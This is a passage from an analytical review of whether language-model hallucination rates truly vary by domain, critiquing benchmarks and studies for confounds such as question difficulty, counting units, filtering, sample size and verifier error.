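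Some researchers settle for checking whether rankings are stable. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, built a benchmark of cultural values on a framework that Welzel helped to develop, and they note that the human index behind part of it fails invariance across countries. They tested whether language models kept roughly the same order when conditions changed. They varied the topic and the model's role for all 20 models, and the language and sampling temperature (the amount of randomness in a model's answers) for 11 of them. The rankings agreed far more than chance would explain, but absolute scores moved by more than 20% of the scale in some cases. They advise against interpreting a score without knowing which mix of topics and roles produced it.

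## Benchmark results broken down by domain

Benchmark results broken down by domain can show two patterns. One is a difference in level, where nearly every model has a higher fabrication rate in one domain than in another. The other is a change in ranking, where, for example, the best model in law is only average in health. People tend to cite both as evidence that hallucination varies by domain, but they support different conclusions. A difference in level may come from the models or from the questions, and the responses alone can't show which. A change in ranking is mostly free of this ambiguity because all the models were given the same questions.

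### Differences in level

*HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the widest differences in hallucination scores. It tested 14 models on 10,923 prompts covering nine tasks. The models are now old (GPT-4 was among the strongest), but few benchmarks have covered such varied work. The paper says GPT-4's hallucination scores ranged from 4% to 86% depending on the task, although its results also include a score of 3% for summaries of news articles.

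The 4% and the 86% come from very different tasks. For the 4%, GPT-4 wrote Python programs to solve problems from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and a script looked up every package the programs imported in the public index of Python packages. For the 86%, GPT-4 answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether 7411 is prime, whether a senator from a given state attended a given college, and whether a series of flights connects two cities. The right answer was yes to every question about primes and no to all the others, so a model's score could depend heavily on whether it tended to say yes or no. RedPajama-3B, the smallest model tested, did best on this task, with 39%. Many of the errors were also reasoning failures, which *HalluHard* excludes from its definition of hallucination (its example is 1 + 1 = 3).

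Three of the nine tasks consisted of prompts that a model should decline. In one, the model had to describe a famous meeting between two people whose lives never overlapped. Any answer other than a refusal or a denial counted as a hallucination, so GPT-4's hallucination score was 100%, even though it accepted the false premise in almost none of the prompts. Ravichander and colleagues therefore also report how often each model responded and a "utility" score. On tasks like this one, utility is the share of prompts that the model declined. On the other tasks, it is the average share of supported facts, with a refusal scoring zero.

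*HalluHard* covers fields closer to the usual meaning of "domain": law, research papers, medical guidelines and coding. The model under test answers an opening question, and another model then asks two follow-up questions based on the conversation. Outside coding, a judging model checks whether each sampled claim cites a real source and whether that source supports the claim. The table gives hallucination rates, as percentages, for some of the systems tested, in the order Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek.

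| System | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with web search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.0 | 88.6 | 89.0 | 48.3 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 55.7 | 88.6 | 88.1 | 74.6 |

All 15 systems without web search had higher rates in research and medicine than in law and coding. Their average rates were 88% in both research and medicine, 55% in law and 50% in coding. The domains also differ in where the questions came from, what the benchmark counted and how the conversations developed, so these results don't necessarily mean that models are more honest or careful about law than about medicine.

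The law questions include bar exam questions about general doctrine. Some of the law questions came from the dataset that Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) built for *Hallucination-Free?*, a study of legal research tools. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini wrote the research questions from the abstracts of papers, half of which had only 5 to 30 citations. A model can answer a question about the rules of evidence from any textbook, but it may have seen very little about a paper with five citations. *HalluHard* examined such niche knowledge in a separate controlled experiment.

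A domain's rate depends heavily on which questions are chosen. The coding questions cover four programming languages in equal numbers, and GPT-5 (without extended reasoning) had a rate of 28.7% in Python, 47.3% in R, 62.0% in Elixir and 63.3% in Scala. Its overall coding rate, 50.3%, is the average of these four. Its rate in law was 52.8%, so coding would have looked much safer than law if all the questions had been about Python, and riskier if they had all been about Scala.

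The counting rule also changes between columns. In law, research and medicine, the rate is the share of claims that fail the check. In coding, it is the share of responses with at least one invented package, import or function call. If each coding response contained five items to check and errors occurred independently, Opus's rate of 25.7% of responses would correspond to only about 6% of items, because 1 − 0.942⁵ is about 0.26. Counting the same way in every domain would therefore widen the gap between coding and the other domains, whereas asking only about Scala would narrow it. The published rates are not enough to calculate the gap after correcting for both.

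Hallucination rates rose from turn to turn in the three domains with citations, which *HalluHard* attributes to models building on their own earlier mistakes. In the research conversations, between 4% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later. In coding the rate fell, apparently because the follow-up questions narrowed the task from building something to fixing one function. The gaps between coding and the other domains would therefore have been smaller in a single-turn benchmark, and might have been larger in one with ten turns.

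### How filtering questions moves the level

A benchmark can avoid some of these problems by using the same format and counting rule in every domain, as Jackson and colleagues did in AA-Omniscience. All 6,000 of its questions ask for a short, exact answer, but they require different kinds of knowledge. One law item asks which county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas case, a detail that probably appears in very few documents. An anatomy item asks how many arteries enter the lesser pelvis in adult men, which many textbooks cover. Questions with equally short answers can therefore differ in difficulty, though two items don't establish how the domains compare on average.

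Jackson and colleagues also filtered the questions for difficulty, which partly determines how high the scores are in each domain. If models already know most of the business facts in the source documents, a filter can remove the easy questions until business looks about as hard as law. The business scores then reflect performance on the remaining questions and are little evidence of how well models know business overall.

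Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) removed "saturated" questions from the benchmark, meaning those so easy that they no longer separated models. Most models' scores dropped, which the firm attributes to the change in the dataset and not to any decline in the models. If one domain had more saturated questions than another, its scores would have dropped further, and the gap between the two would have changed without any model answering differently.

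A filter affects some measures more than others. For example, a model might get 600 of a domain's 1,000 questions right and 250 wrong, and abstain on 150. The designers might then remove 200 of the questions it got right.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 50% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 25% | 31% |
| Omniscience Index (right minus wrong, as a percentage of all questions) | 35 | 19 |
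| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 62.5% | 62.5% |

The last measure, which AA-Omniscience calls the hallucination rate, doesn't change, because its denominator never included the removed questions. This is an advantage for comparing domains, but it holds only when the removed questions are ones the model had answered correctly. A filter that also removed ambiguous questions, or questions that led models to a particular wrong answer, would change this rate too.

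Jackson and colleagues normalise their chart of results by domain, so that in each domain green marks the highest score of any model tested and red marks the lowest. A model that scored 40 in law and −20 in health would be green in both if no other model did better. The colours show how a model compares with others in each domain, not which domain is worse, and Jackson and colleagues don't claim that models fabricate more in one domain than in another. Artificial Analysis still presents its domain results this way, which is sensible given the limits on what can be identified from responses.

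Separate rates for each domain can be calculated from the 600 questions that the firm has released, but Jackson and colleagues warn that domain results from this subset are unreliable. With six domains, there are about 100 questions in each on average. A rate near 50% then has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, and a difference between two domains, such as law and health, has a margin of about 14. The margins are even wider for the hallucination rate, which leaves out every question that the model answered correctly. The subset works well for overall scores, where Artificial Analysis found a correlation of 0.991 between public and private questions across 86 models.

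### Changes in ranking

AA-Omniscience is more informative about which models do better in which domains. In November 2025, Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 led in business, and xAI's Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Weaker models' ranks also varied by domain. Grok 4 Fast came seventh in science, engineering and mathematics but sixteenth of 36 overall.

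A lead in a domain is harder to interpret, because the index rewards both knowledge and caution. GPT-5 and Grok 4 both answered 39% of all the questions correctly. Of the remaining questions, GPT-5 answered 81% wrongly and Grok 4 answered 64% wrongly, which gives indices of about −10 and 0. Since both models had the same share of correct answers, the whole difference came from how often they guessed. The index therefore can't show whether Grok 4 led in health because it answered more questions correctly there or because it guessed less often.

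Some of the leads may also be luck. Only three models scored above zero overall, and the best reached 4.8. With about 1,000 questions in a domain, the choice of questions alone gives a single model's index a margin of error of roughly 5 points either way. The margin for a difference between two models is probably smaller, because they answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong, but a lead of a point or two would still be weak evidence that one model is better at law. Jackson and colleagues found that the overall index hardly changed when they ran the test ten times, but this shows only that models answer the same questions consistently, and a different set of questions could still have produced a different leader.

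Scores have risen a lot since then, but which model ranks first still depends on the measure. In the October 2026 version, Artificial Analysis gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 the highest score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%. The difference implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, more than half of the 21% it didn't get right. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. LFM3-1.7B is next at 8%, though it is probably too small to hold much knowledge of six professional fields. A model with little knowledge can still have a very low hallucination rate if it says it doesn't know instead of guessing.

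To compare whole rankings and not only the leaders, researchers use Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if two domains put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. Ravichander and colleagues conclude from such correlations that no single domain is highly predictive of hallucination in the others. The utility scores in their tables give these values:

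| Pair of tasks in *HALOGEN* | Rank correlation across 14 models |
|---|---|
| Biographies and counting questions | 0.95 |
| Summarising and simplifying text | 0.93 |
| Biographies and code packages | −0.07 |
| Biographies and yes-or-no reasoning | −0.34 |

The first two rows show that scores can differ widely between tasks with little change in how the models rank. GPT-4's hallucination score was 13% for biographies and 63% for counting questions (such as how many planets have names beginning with M), yet the models rank in almost the same order on both tasks.

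The two low correlations may be due largely to the tasks rather than to models having different weaknesses in different domains. On code packages, all 14 models had a utility between 0.91 and 0.96, so tiny differences determined their order, which can't be expected to correlate strongly with anything else. Alpaca 7B, one of the three models tied for the top, invented no packages but often failed to write a useful program. In the yes-or-no task, the models' scores differ by 50 points, but the fixed pattern of correct answers raises the scores of models with some answering habits and lowers the scores of others. A negative correlation with biographies may therefore mean that the better-informed models happened to have a habit that lowered their scores.

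In *HalluHard*, by contrast, the ranking of models barely changes between domains, even though the rates differ by tens of points. For the 15 systems without web search, the rates in the main table give rank correlations from 0.72 (medicine and coding) to 0.96 (research and medicine). A buyer who chose a model by its law results would have made a reasonable choice for medicine too. The rankings agree partly because the list includes small and large versions of the same models, and any sensible test would put GPT-5-nano below GPT-5.2-thinking. Correlations among the few best models, which matter more to a buyer, could be lower.

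Most of the disagreement between coding and the other domains comes from the two DeepSeek models. Without them, the correlation between medicine and coding rises from 0.72 to 0.87. DeepSeek-Reasoner and Gemini 3 Flash had the same hallucination rate in research, nearly the same rate in medicine, and rates within four points of each other in law. In coding, DeepSeek-Reasoner's rate was 26 points higher. The difficulty of the coding questions can't explain this gap, because both models answered the same opening questions. The result can support the claim that DeepSeek-Reasoner is unusually prone to inventing packages and functions, compared with models that do about as well in other domains.

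### What web search does to the gaps

Gaps between domains can shrink or reverse when the same model answers the same opening questions with web search, so they are not fixed traits of the domains. In *HalluHard*, Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rates without search ranged from 25.7% in coding to 85.6% in medicine. With search, the rates in all four domains were between 29.0% and 33.0%. The rate in law went from 41 points below the rate in medicine to almost 4 points above it.

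Chance doesn't explain a change of this size. When *HalluHard* altered Opus's sampling temperature, none of the four rates moved by more than two points. But the small rise in coding with search, from 25.7% to 29.0%, could easily be noise, since each condition had 600 responses.

With search, GPT-5.2-thinking's spread across domains narrowed only from 43 points to 37. Its rates in research and medicine fell by about a third but remained well above its rate in law, while its rate in coding fell by half. Search nearly removed the domain gap for Opus but not for GPT-5.2-thinking, so the size of the gap depends on the system as well as the domain.

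Trouble opening PDF files may explain part of GPT-5.2-thinking's remaining gap between research and law. In the research domain, both models became much better at citing papers that exist. References that failed the check fell from 38.6% to 7.0% of claims for Opus and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking. But GPT-5.2-thinking improved less at citing sources that supported what it wrote. Its unsupported content fell from 73.8% to 51.6%, compared with a fall from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus. *HalluHard* notes that GPT-5.2-thinking tended to retrieve research papers, often as PDF files that the models couldn't open from a link, whereas Claude relied more on encyclopedic sources.

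The items also differ between the two conditions. The opening questions were the same, but each model chose its own claims and sources, and the follow-up questions depended on its earlier answers. A model that uses search to find easily supported statements can lower its rate without becoming more careful about difficult ones.

The effect of search points to something particular about law. Search lowered Opus's hallucination rate by 54 points in research and 56 in medicine, but by only 12 in law. GPT-5.2-thinking's rate fell by 23 points in research and 25 in medicine, but rose by 2 in law. Each figure compares a model with itself in a single domain, so differences in question difficulty between domains mostly cancel out. The claim that search helps less in law is therefore better supported than the claim that models hallucinate less in law, although it rests on only two models.

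Magesh and colleagues give reasons to expect this. Legal questions often have no single document that answers them, because the rule comes from a series of judgments. A passage may also closely match the wording of a question and still be useless because it comes from the wrong jurisdiction or from a decision that has since been overruled. The result could have other causes, such as bar exam questions that depend more on applying a rule than on looking one up, or a judging model that grades legal citations more strictly.

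Like search, reasoning effort can change the results. GPT-5.2's rate in law fell from 46.4% with no extended reasoning to 25.7% at the highest reasoning effort. That drop of about 21 points is larger than the average gap between law and coding, which was 5 points. A benchmark that compares domains therefore needs to state the settings as well as the model, because a gap measured under one configuration may not hold under another.

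### Rates from real conversations

A benchmark's hallucination rate for medicine depends on which medical questions its designers chose. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) avoided this in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* by using questions that people had really asked. They took 400 English conversations, each with two questions and two answers, from a collection of one million that users had with 25 models between April and August 2023. Human annotators labelled all 800 answers and found hallucinations in 251 (31.4%).

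The researchers then used a clustering program to sort the conversations into 24 topics and reported a rate for each. Mathematics and dates had the highest rates, both 60%. The rate was 36.36% for medical and health information, 28.13% for finance and investment, and zero for "Philosophy, Definitions & Legal Concepts". Taken literally, these figures would mean that health is a much riskier subject than legal concepts.

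Most topics have far too few answers to give a reliable hallucination rate. The 800 answers are spread over 24 topics, an average of 33 each, and the rates are published without the number of answers in each topic. A rate of 36.36% could come from 8 hallucinations in 22 answers, in which case the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 57%. The rates of zero are no more reliable. A topic with 20 answers and a true rate of 14% would still have about a 5% chance of showing no hallucinations.

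These calculations treat each answer as independent, so they overstate the precision of the results. The 251 hallucinated answers came from 163 conversations, and in 88 of those, both answers were hallucinated. If the two answers had been independent, there would have been about 39 such conversations. The effective number of cases per topic is therefore smaller than the number of answers.

Comparing topics is also harder here than in an ordinary benchmark, where every model answers every question, because each user in these conversations talked to one model. Nearly half of the conversations were with Vicuna-13B, a small open model of that period, and the rest were spread over 24 others. If the people who asked about finance happened to get stronger models than the people who asked about dates, the two topics would have different rates for that reason alone.

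The labels also cover more than false statements of fact. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher counted 85 of the 251 hallucinations as conflicts with the user's input, such as an answer that describes a drug when the user asked how to make it. They also counted arithmetic errors, which helps explain why mathematics came first. They left out conversations about writing code because such output is hard to judge objectively.

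Real conversations provide a realistic mix of easy and hard questions. A much larger sample of them could show how many false answers users receive on each topic, but not whether the models or the questions are responsible.

### Comparing studies of a single domain

Many claims about domains come from comparing separate studies, such as one on law and another on medicine. These comparisons can mislead even when both studies are careful. Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested three commercial legal research tools, which search a legal database before they answer. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the queries, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33%. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, found a hallucination rate of 1.47% for models that write clinical notes. Taken at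 face value, these rates would mean that AI fabricates between 12 and 22 times as often in law as in medicine.

| | Legal tools | Clinical notes |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Magesh and colleagues | Asgari and colleagues |
| Task | answer a legal question from a large database | write up a clinical text |
| Sample | 202 queries for each tool | 12,999 sentences from 18 set-ups |
| Unit | whole answer | single sentence |
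| Checked by | legal experts | clinicians |
| Rate | 17–33% | 1.47% |

The unit of measurement alone could account for most of the twentyfold difference. The clinical rate is per sentence, while a whole legal answer counts as hallucinated if anything in it is false or if it cites a source that doesn't support it. If errors fell on sentences independently, a 20-sentence clinical note would have a 26% chance (1 − 0.9853²⁰) of containing at least one hallucination, and a 30-sentence note would have a 36% chance. These figures fall within or slightly above the range for the legal tools. Errors probably cluster in some notes, which would make the true share of notes with a hallucination lower.

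Answer length has a similar effect among the legal tools. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219, and Magesh and colleagues point out that longer answers have more chances to contain errors. If Lexis+ AI had made errors at the same rate per word but written as much as Westlaw, the share of its answers with errors would have risen from 17% to about 26%. By this rough estimate, length explains a little over half of the gap between the two tools.

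The tasks differ even more than the units. A model writing up a consultation is given the relevant facts, whereas a legal research tool has to find the right documents among a vast number, determine which are still good law and apply them. Magesh and colleagues also designed many of their queries to probe weak points. Seventy of the 202 concerned particular jurisdictions or recent changes in the law, and 22 contained a false premise, such as that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight meant for someone's solar panels. A fairer comparison for the clinical notes might be the news summaries in *HALOGEN*, where GPT-4's hallucination score was 3%. That would suggest that working from a supplied text keeps hallucination rates low in any field.

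Hallucination rates vary widely within medicine. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* reports rates of 23–25% for four models that summarised reports of thrombectomies (operations to remove blood clots) in stroke patients. The most common error was naming the wrong side of the body for a blood vessel. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of this kind, notes that published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%. Rates in law also vary widely. Magesh and colleagues cite earlier research in which general-purpose models hallucinated on 58% to 82% of legal queries.

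These ranges are wide enough that the choice of studies determines which field looks worse. Comparing Westlaw's 33% with the clinical notes' 1.47% makes law look more than twenty times as bad as medicine, but comparing Lexis+ AI's 17% with the thrombectomy summaries' 23–25% makes medicine look worse.

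## Experiments that hold question type and obscurity constant

Suppose a model fabricates on 10% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones, in law and health alike. If 80% of a benchmark's law questions are hard, the measured rate in law is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. If only 30% of the health questions are hard, the rate in health is 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 10% = 22%. The benchmark shows a 20-point gap even though the model behaves identically in both domains.

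Reweighting both domains to the same mix of easy and hard questions removes the gap. With half the questions hard, the rate is 30% in each. Epidemiologists call this standardisation and use it to adjust for age when they compare death rates in two towns. Reweighting can also reveal a gap in the opposite direction. If the model instead fabricated on 20% of easy and 60% of hard health questions, the measured rate in health would be 32%, still below the 42% in law, although the rate would be 10 points higher in health at each level of difficulty.

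A law firm whose questions are 80% hard should still expect a rate of 42%. The reweighted rate is for judging whether the model behaves differently in law.

Reweighting works only if both domains contain some questions of each kind and "hard" means the same in both. Researchers can't use models' own scores to decide what counts as hard. *KGHaluBench*, for example, weights types of entity, such as fictional characters, partly by the average score on questions about them. An analyst who used these weights to compare the types would remove any real difference in behaviour along with the difference in difficulty. Researchers therefore usually measure difficulty by obscurity, meaning how little people have written about a subject, because it doesn't depend on the models' answers.

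In published results, too, an effect of question type can look like an effect of domain. *HalluScan* (2026) reports that small models had a hallucination rate of 93% in its "scientific" domain and 2.5% in its "commonsense" domain. The scientific questions came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. The commonsense ones came from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test of school science. Because the two sets differ in question type, the 90-point gap is very little evidence about how models perform on science.

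### One template for real and invented items

Alongside its main benchmark, *HalluHard* includes a smaller experiment on whether hallucination depends on domain. It has 350 short questions about arts, research, geography, history and science. In arts and research, 50 questions per domain are about real but niche items, namely works by lesser-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. Another 50 per domain are about invented artworks and papers. Both sets use the same question templates, such as who created an artwork or which journal published a paper. The other three domains have 50 questions each, on facts that are either extremely obscure or invented, such as the official elevation of the nonexistent Mount Everbriar.

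*HalluHard* concludes that hallucination does not seem to depend on domain. In arts and research, it depended on whether the item was niche or invented. Models tended to give false answers about niche items and to abstain on invented ones. The paper suggests this is because a niche item has left some traces in the training data, so a guess could be right, while an invented item has left none. Extended reasoning made GPT-5.2 abstain much more, especially on niche items, but the DeepSeek models showed the opposite trend.

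The contrast between niche and invented items is well supported, since it appears in two domains with the templates held constant. The conclusion about domains is weaker, because the templates differ between domains. The art questions ask about things like a work's medium, for which "oil on canvas" is often a correct guess, while the research questions include a paper's DOI, a long identifier that is almost impossible to guess. The mix of obscure and invented facts may also vary across geography, history and science, which alone can change the rate.

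The samples are also small. With 50 questions in a category, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and the difference between two such rates has a margin of about 20. If a model's true rates in two domains were 45% and 55%, an experiment of this size would find a significant difference only about one time in six. Finding it four times in five would take nearly 400 questions per domain. Testing more models only partly helps, because they all answer the same 50 questions.

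An experiment like *HalluHard*'s could miss differences as large as some found in other data. In *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of 4,000 Arabic responses, the hallucination rate was 35.3% for history, 46.4% for science, 47.5% for geography and 49.7% for Islamic knowledge. These are raw rates, so harder questions may explain some of the differences. With 50 responses per domain, a comparison of history and Islamic knowledge would miss the 14.4-point difference about two times in three. *HalluHard*'s experiment is therefore evidence against a very large effect of domain, but not against a moderate one.

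### Medicines, animals, plants and bacteria that do not exist

No model has any information about invented items, so the right response is the same in every domain. Bang and colleagues used far more of these items than *HalluHard* did. They recombined words from real names to make 2,000 names each for medicines, animals, plants and bacteria, and checked databases to confirm that none existed. They then asked 13 models from 2024 for information about each one and counted how often the models treated it as real. The table gives these false acceptance rates, as percentages, for five of the models.

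| Model | Medicines | Animals | Plants | Bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 9.2 | 10.9 | 14.0 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4o | 21.8 | 68.2 | 82.1 | 91.4 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 10.8 | 61.9 | 75.6 | 93.6 |
| Mistral Nemo | 95.7 | 73.6 | 96.3 | 97.9 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.0 | 78.0 | 76.1 | 89.8 |

All 13 models accepted more invented bacteria than invented medicines. A difference as large as GPT-4o's 70 points can't be due to chance, since the margin of error with 2,000 names is about 2 points.

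Some of the difference probably comes from caution about medicine. The Gemma models scored zero because they refused to discuss any medicine, real or invented, so their scores don't show that they could recognise a fake. Other models may do the same to a lesser extent. This would be a real difference in behaviour between domains, but researchers need to ask about real medicines as well to detect it.

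The made-up names may also differ in how convincing they are. A Latin name such as *Penapis lusitanica* has the same form as the names of many real species about which little has been written. Hedged answers also complicate the grading. Claude described the non-existent *Koponeniella brandegeei* as a flowering plant native to Mexico, then added that this was all it could say with confidence. Bang and colleagues note that Claude models often hedged like this even when they accepted a name.

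Convincing names can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3.1-405B received the same names and its rates differed by less than 5 points. Its low rates leave less room for a gap, but the logit scale of item response theory accounts for this. On that scale, the step from medicines to bacteria is 3.6 for GPT-4o and only 0.3 for Llama, so the two models respond differently to the change of domain, however difficult the names are.

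Bang and colleagues also asked about invented businesses and events in real places, and grouped the places by how often their names appear in books. Models accepted the most fakes for places of medium frequency. (One sentence in the paper has this reversed, but its appendix and its explanation both match this result.) They suggest that a model has enough information about a famous place to spot a fake, and can detect that it has little information about an obscure one. *HalluHard*'s explanation for niche items is similar. If both are right, fabrication peaks where a model has a little information, rather than rising steadily with obscurity, and a control that only sorts questions into "easy" and "hard" would miss this.

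Hallucination rates depend on the kind of fact requested, even when the subject is invented. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tested four models on 3,000 made-up subjects, with questions about 15 different relations between a subject and an answer. It measured how closely a linear formula reproduces the model's internal step from subject to answer. Models hallucinated more on relations where the formula worked well, with a correlation of about 0.68 after controlling for prompt and name length. Questions in different domains ask about different relations, so matching them on obscurity alone doesn't make them comparable.

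### Well-known and little-known subjects

Researchers can also keep the task the same and change how well known the subject is. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) did this within mental health in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*. They asked GPT-4o for two literature reviews on each of three disorders, one general and one on digital treatments, with at least 20 references per review. For each type of review, they changed only the name of the disorder in the prompt. They then searched several databases for all 176 references.

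| Disorder | General review | Digital treatments | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 1 of 35 | 3 of 33 | 6% |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 | 11 of 24 | 28% |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 | 4 of 17 | 29% |

The last column is the share of references that GPT-4o fabricated. The 23-point gap is within one field, so a benchmark's rate for "mental health" would depend heavily on which disorders it covered. But the specialised review had the higher rate for binge eating disorder and not for body dysmorphic disorder, which doesn't fit the idea that narrower topics are always worse. The study used only one output per prompt, so it compares six pieces of text, and the references within each are unlikely to be independent.

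The prompt was identical, but the task may not have been equally hard. Linardon and colleagues note that more than 100 trials have tested digital treatments for depression, compared with about a dozen for binge eating disorder. A model asked for 20 references may recall the small literature well and still run short of suitable papers. In neurocritical care, a small medical subspecialty, *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT fabricated 27% of its references and Grok 50%. It included no better-known topic for comparison, so these rates can't show that obscurity caused the fabrication.

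Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, used the same wording across four fields and ten models, but the measured fabrication rate still differed by field. It was 26.6% in AI and language processing, 39.4% in biomedicine, 41.8% in climate and environmental science, and 50.1% in structural engineering. Naser attributes the gap to training data, since AI research is freely available online and structural engineers publish mostly in subscription journals. This is plausible, but the study did not measure how much of each field's literature the models had seen.

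Asking for recent papers instead of foundational ones raised the rate of hallucinated references from 55.0% to 74.1%. Both figures are higher than the rate in any field, so the field rates must include other responses, probably those in which models chose papers from a supplied list. If so, the field rates understate how often models invent references from memory. The matching rule, however, overstates it. Naser estimates that 58% of the references counted as hallucinated were probably real papers that narrowly failed to match. If that share were the same in every field, the gap between structural engineering and AI would shrink from about 24 percentage points to 10.

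Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, measured obscurity for each paper separately. GPT-4.1 recommended five papers on each of 20 computer-science topics, and Niimi looked them all up. Among the 81 that were at least partly real, the accuracy of the details GPT-4.1 gave rose with the logarithm of the paper's citation count (r = 0.75) and was almost perfect above about 1,000 citations. The correlation leaves out the other 19 because an invented paper has no citation count. It is therefore evidence that models reproduce the details of famous papers more accurately, but only indirect evidence about when they invent papers.

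### How often a fact appears in training text

All these studies are based on the idea that models fabricate more when their training text contains less about a subject. The theory of one-off facts predicts this, and *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites simulations by Miao and Kearns in which hallucination rose and fell with the novelty of the training set, in line with the theory.

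*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tested the effect of frequency on real models by training them further on 4,000 sentences about pairs of people with overlapping biographies. The experiment varied how often an institution appeared with each person, while keeping the people, the number of sentences about each and the test questions the same. The results support a causal role for frequency, since an institution that had appeared more often with the wrong person pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Accuracy on a fact can therefore depend on the frequency of competing wrong associations as well as the frequency of the fact itself.

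Most researchers can't control the training text, so they use Wikipedia to estimate how often a subject appears in it. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) sorted subjects by monthly page views and found that Llama-3-8B answered correctly 5% of the time for the least viewed and 52% for the most viewed. Wrong answers unconnected to anything the model had learned about the subject fell from 94% to 34% of all answers, while wrong answers that drew on such knowledge rose from 1% to 14%. A domain full of famous subjects would therefore have fewer errors, but a larger share of them would draw on what the model had learned about the subject.

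The effect of obscurity also depends on whether a model abstains. Bang and colleagues wrote 5,000 questions from Wikipedia pages at ten levels of prominence. GPT-4o rarely declined to answer at any level, and more of its answers were wrong on obscure subjects. Llama-3.1-405B declined more often on obscure subjects, and the error rate among the answers it gave hardly changed.

Obscurity can have almost no effect on accuracy when the prompt leaves open which facts to include. *Beyond Questions* (2026) compared model statements about 600 subjects with a reference database. From the least to the most popular group, the share of known facts that GPT-5.4 recalled rose from 24% to 39%, but the share of its statements that were correct rose only from 76% to 79%. For Llama 4 Scout, neither figure changed much. Responses about obscure subjects may contain less information without being much less accurate.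 A short-answer benchmark fixes which fact each response must give, so it is likely to show a stronger effect of obscurity than an open-ended one.

The clearest counter-evidence comes from medicine, where *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) examined how often models invented codes for medical concepts. The correlation between a concept's frequency in 100,000 hospital discharge summaries and the rate of invented codes was −0.04, so frequency explained less than 0.2% of the variation in that rate. However, discharge summaries may be a poor guide to training text, because a disease can be common in hospitals while its numerical code seldom appears online.

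*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) had models choose between two scientists and measured fame by page views, page length and external links. The models made fewer mistakes when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, the opposite of what would be expected if they simply favoured famous names.

### What matching for obscurity leaves out

These mixed results matter for reweighting domains by obscurity, which assumes that equally obscure questions are equally hard. The available measures of obscurity don't guarantee this. A court decision with few Wikipedia readers may appear in hundreds of later judgments, while a drug with the same number of readers may appear in only a handful of documents. Fifty citations can be typical for a paper in one field and low in another. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) avoids such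 proxies by counting how often sequences of words occur in the training text itself, which requires access to that text. Even an exact count would not measure how many steps of reasoning a question requires.

Fixed templates prevent accidental differences in wording, which can have a large effect on hallucination rates. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on coding requests that contain traps such as non-existent software. The hallucination rate was 64% when the prompt presented the task as internal documentation, and 21 points lower (95% interval 8 to 34 points) when the prompt was a question. A benchmark that used one style for software and another for law could produce a domain gap of that size from the wording alone.

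But a template that fits every domain can cover only what the domains have in common, such as names, dates and places of publication. Lawyers also need to know whether a later court has overruled a decision and whether it applies in their state. Doctors need to know whether a dose is safe for a patient with kidney disease. Models could fabricate the dates of judgments and of clinical guidelines equally often and still fabricate answers to these other questions much more often in one domain than in the other.

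## Audits of the graders and fact-checkers

Even when two domains have equally hard questions, their measured hallucination rates can differ because the verifier makes more mistakes in one of them. It can miss a fabrication or flag a true claim as false. If researchers know how often it makes each mistake, they can work out how far the measured rate is from the true one.

### How a verifier's mistakes become a gap

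Let p be the true share of claims that are fabricated. Sensitivity, Se, is the share of fabrications that the verifier catches, and specificity, Sp, is the share of true claims that it passes. Then

observed rate = p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp).

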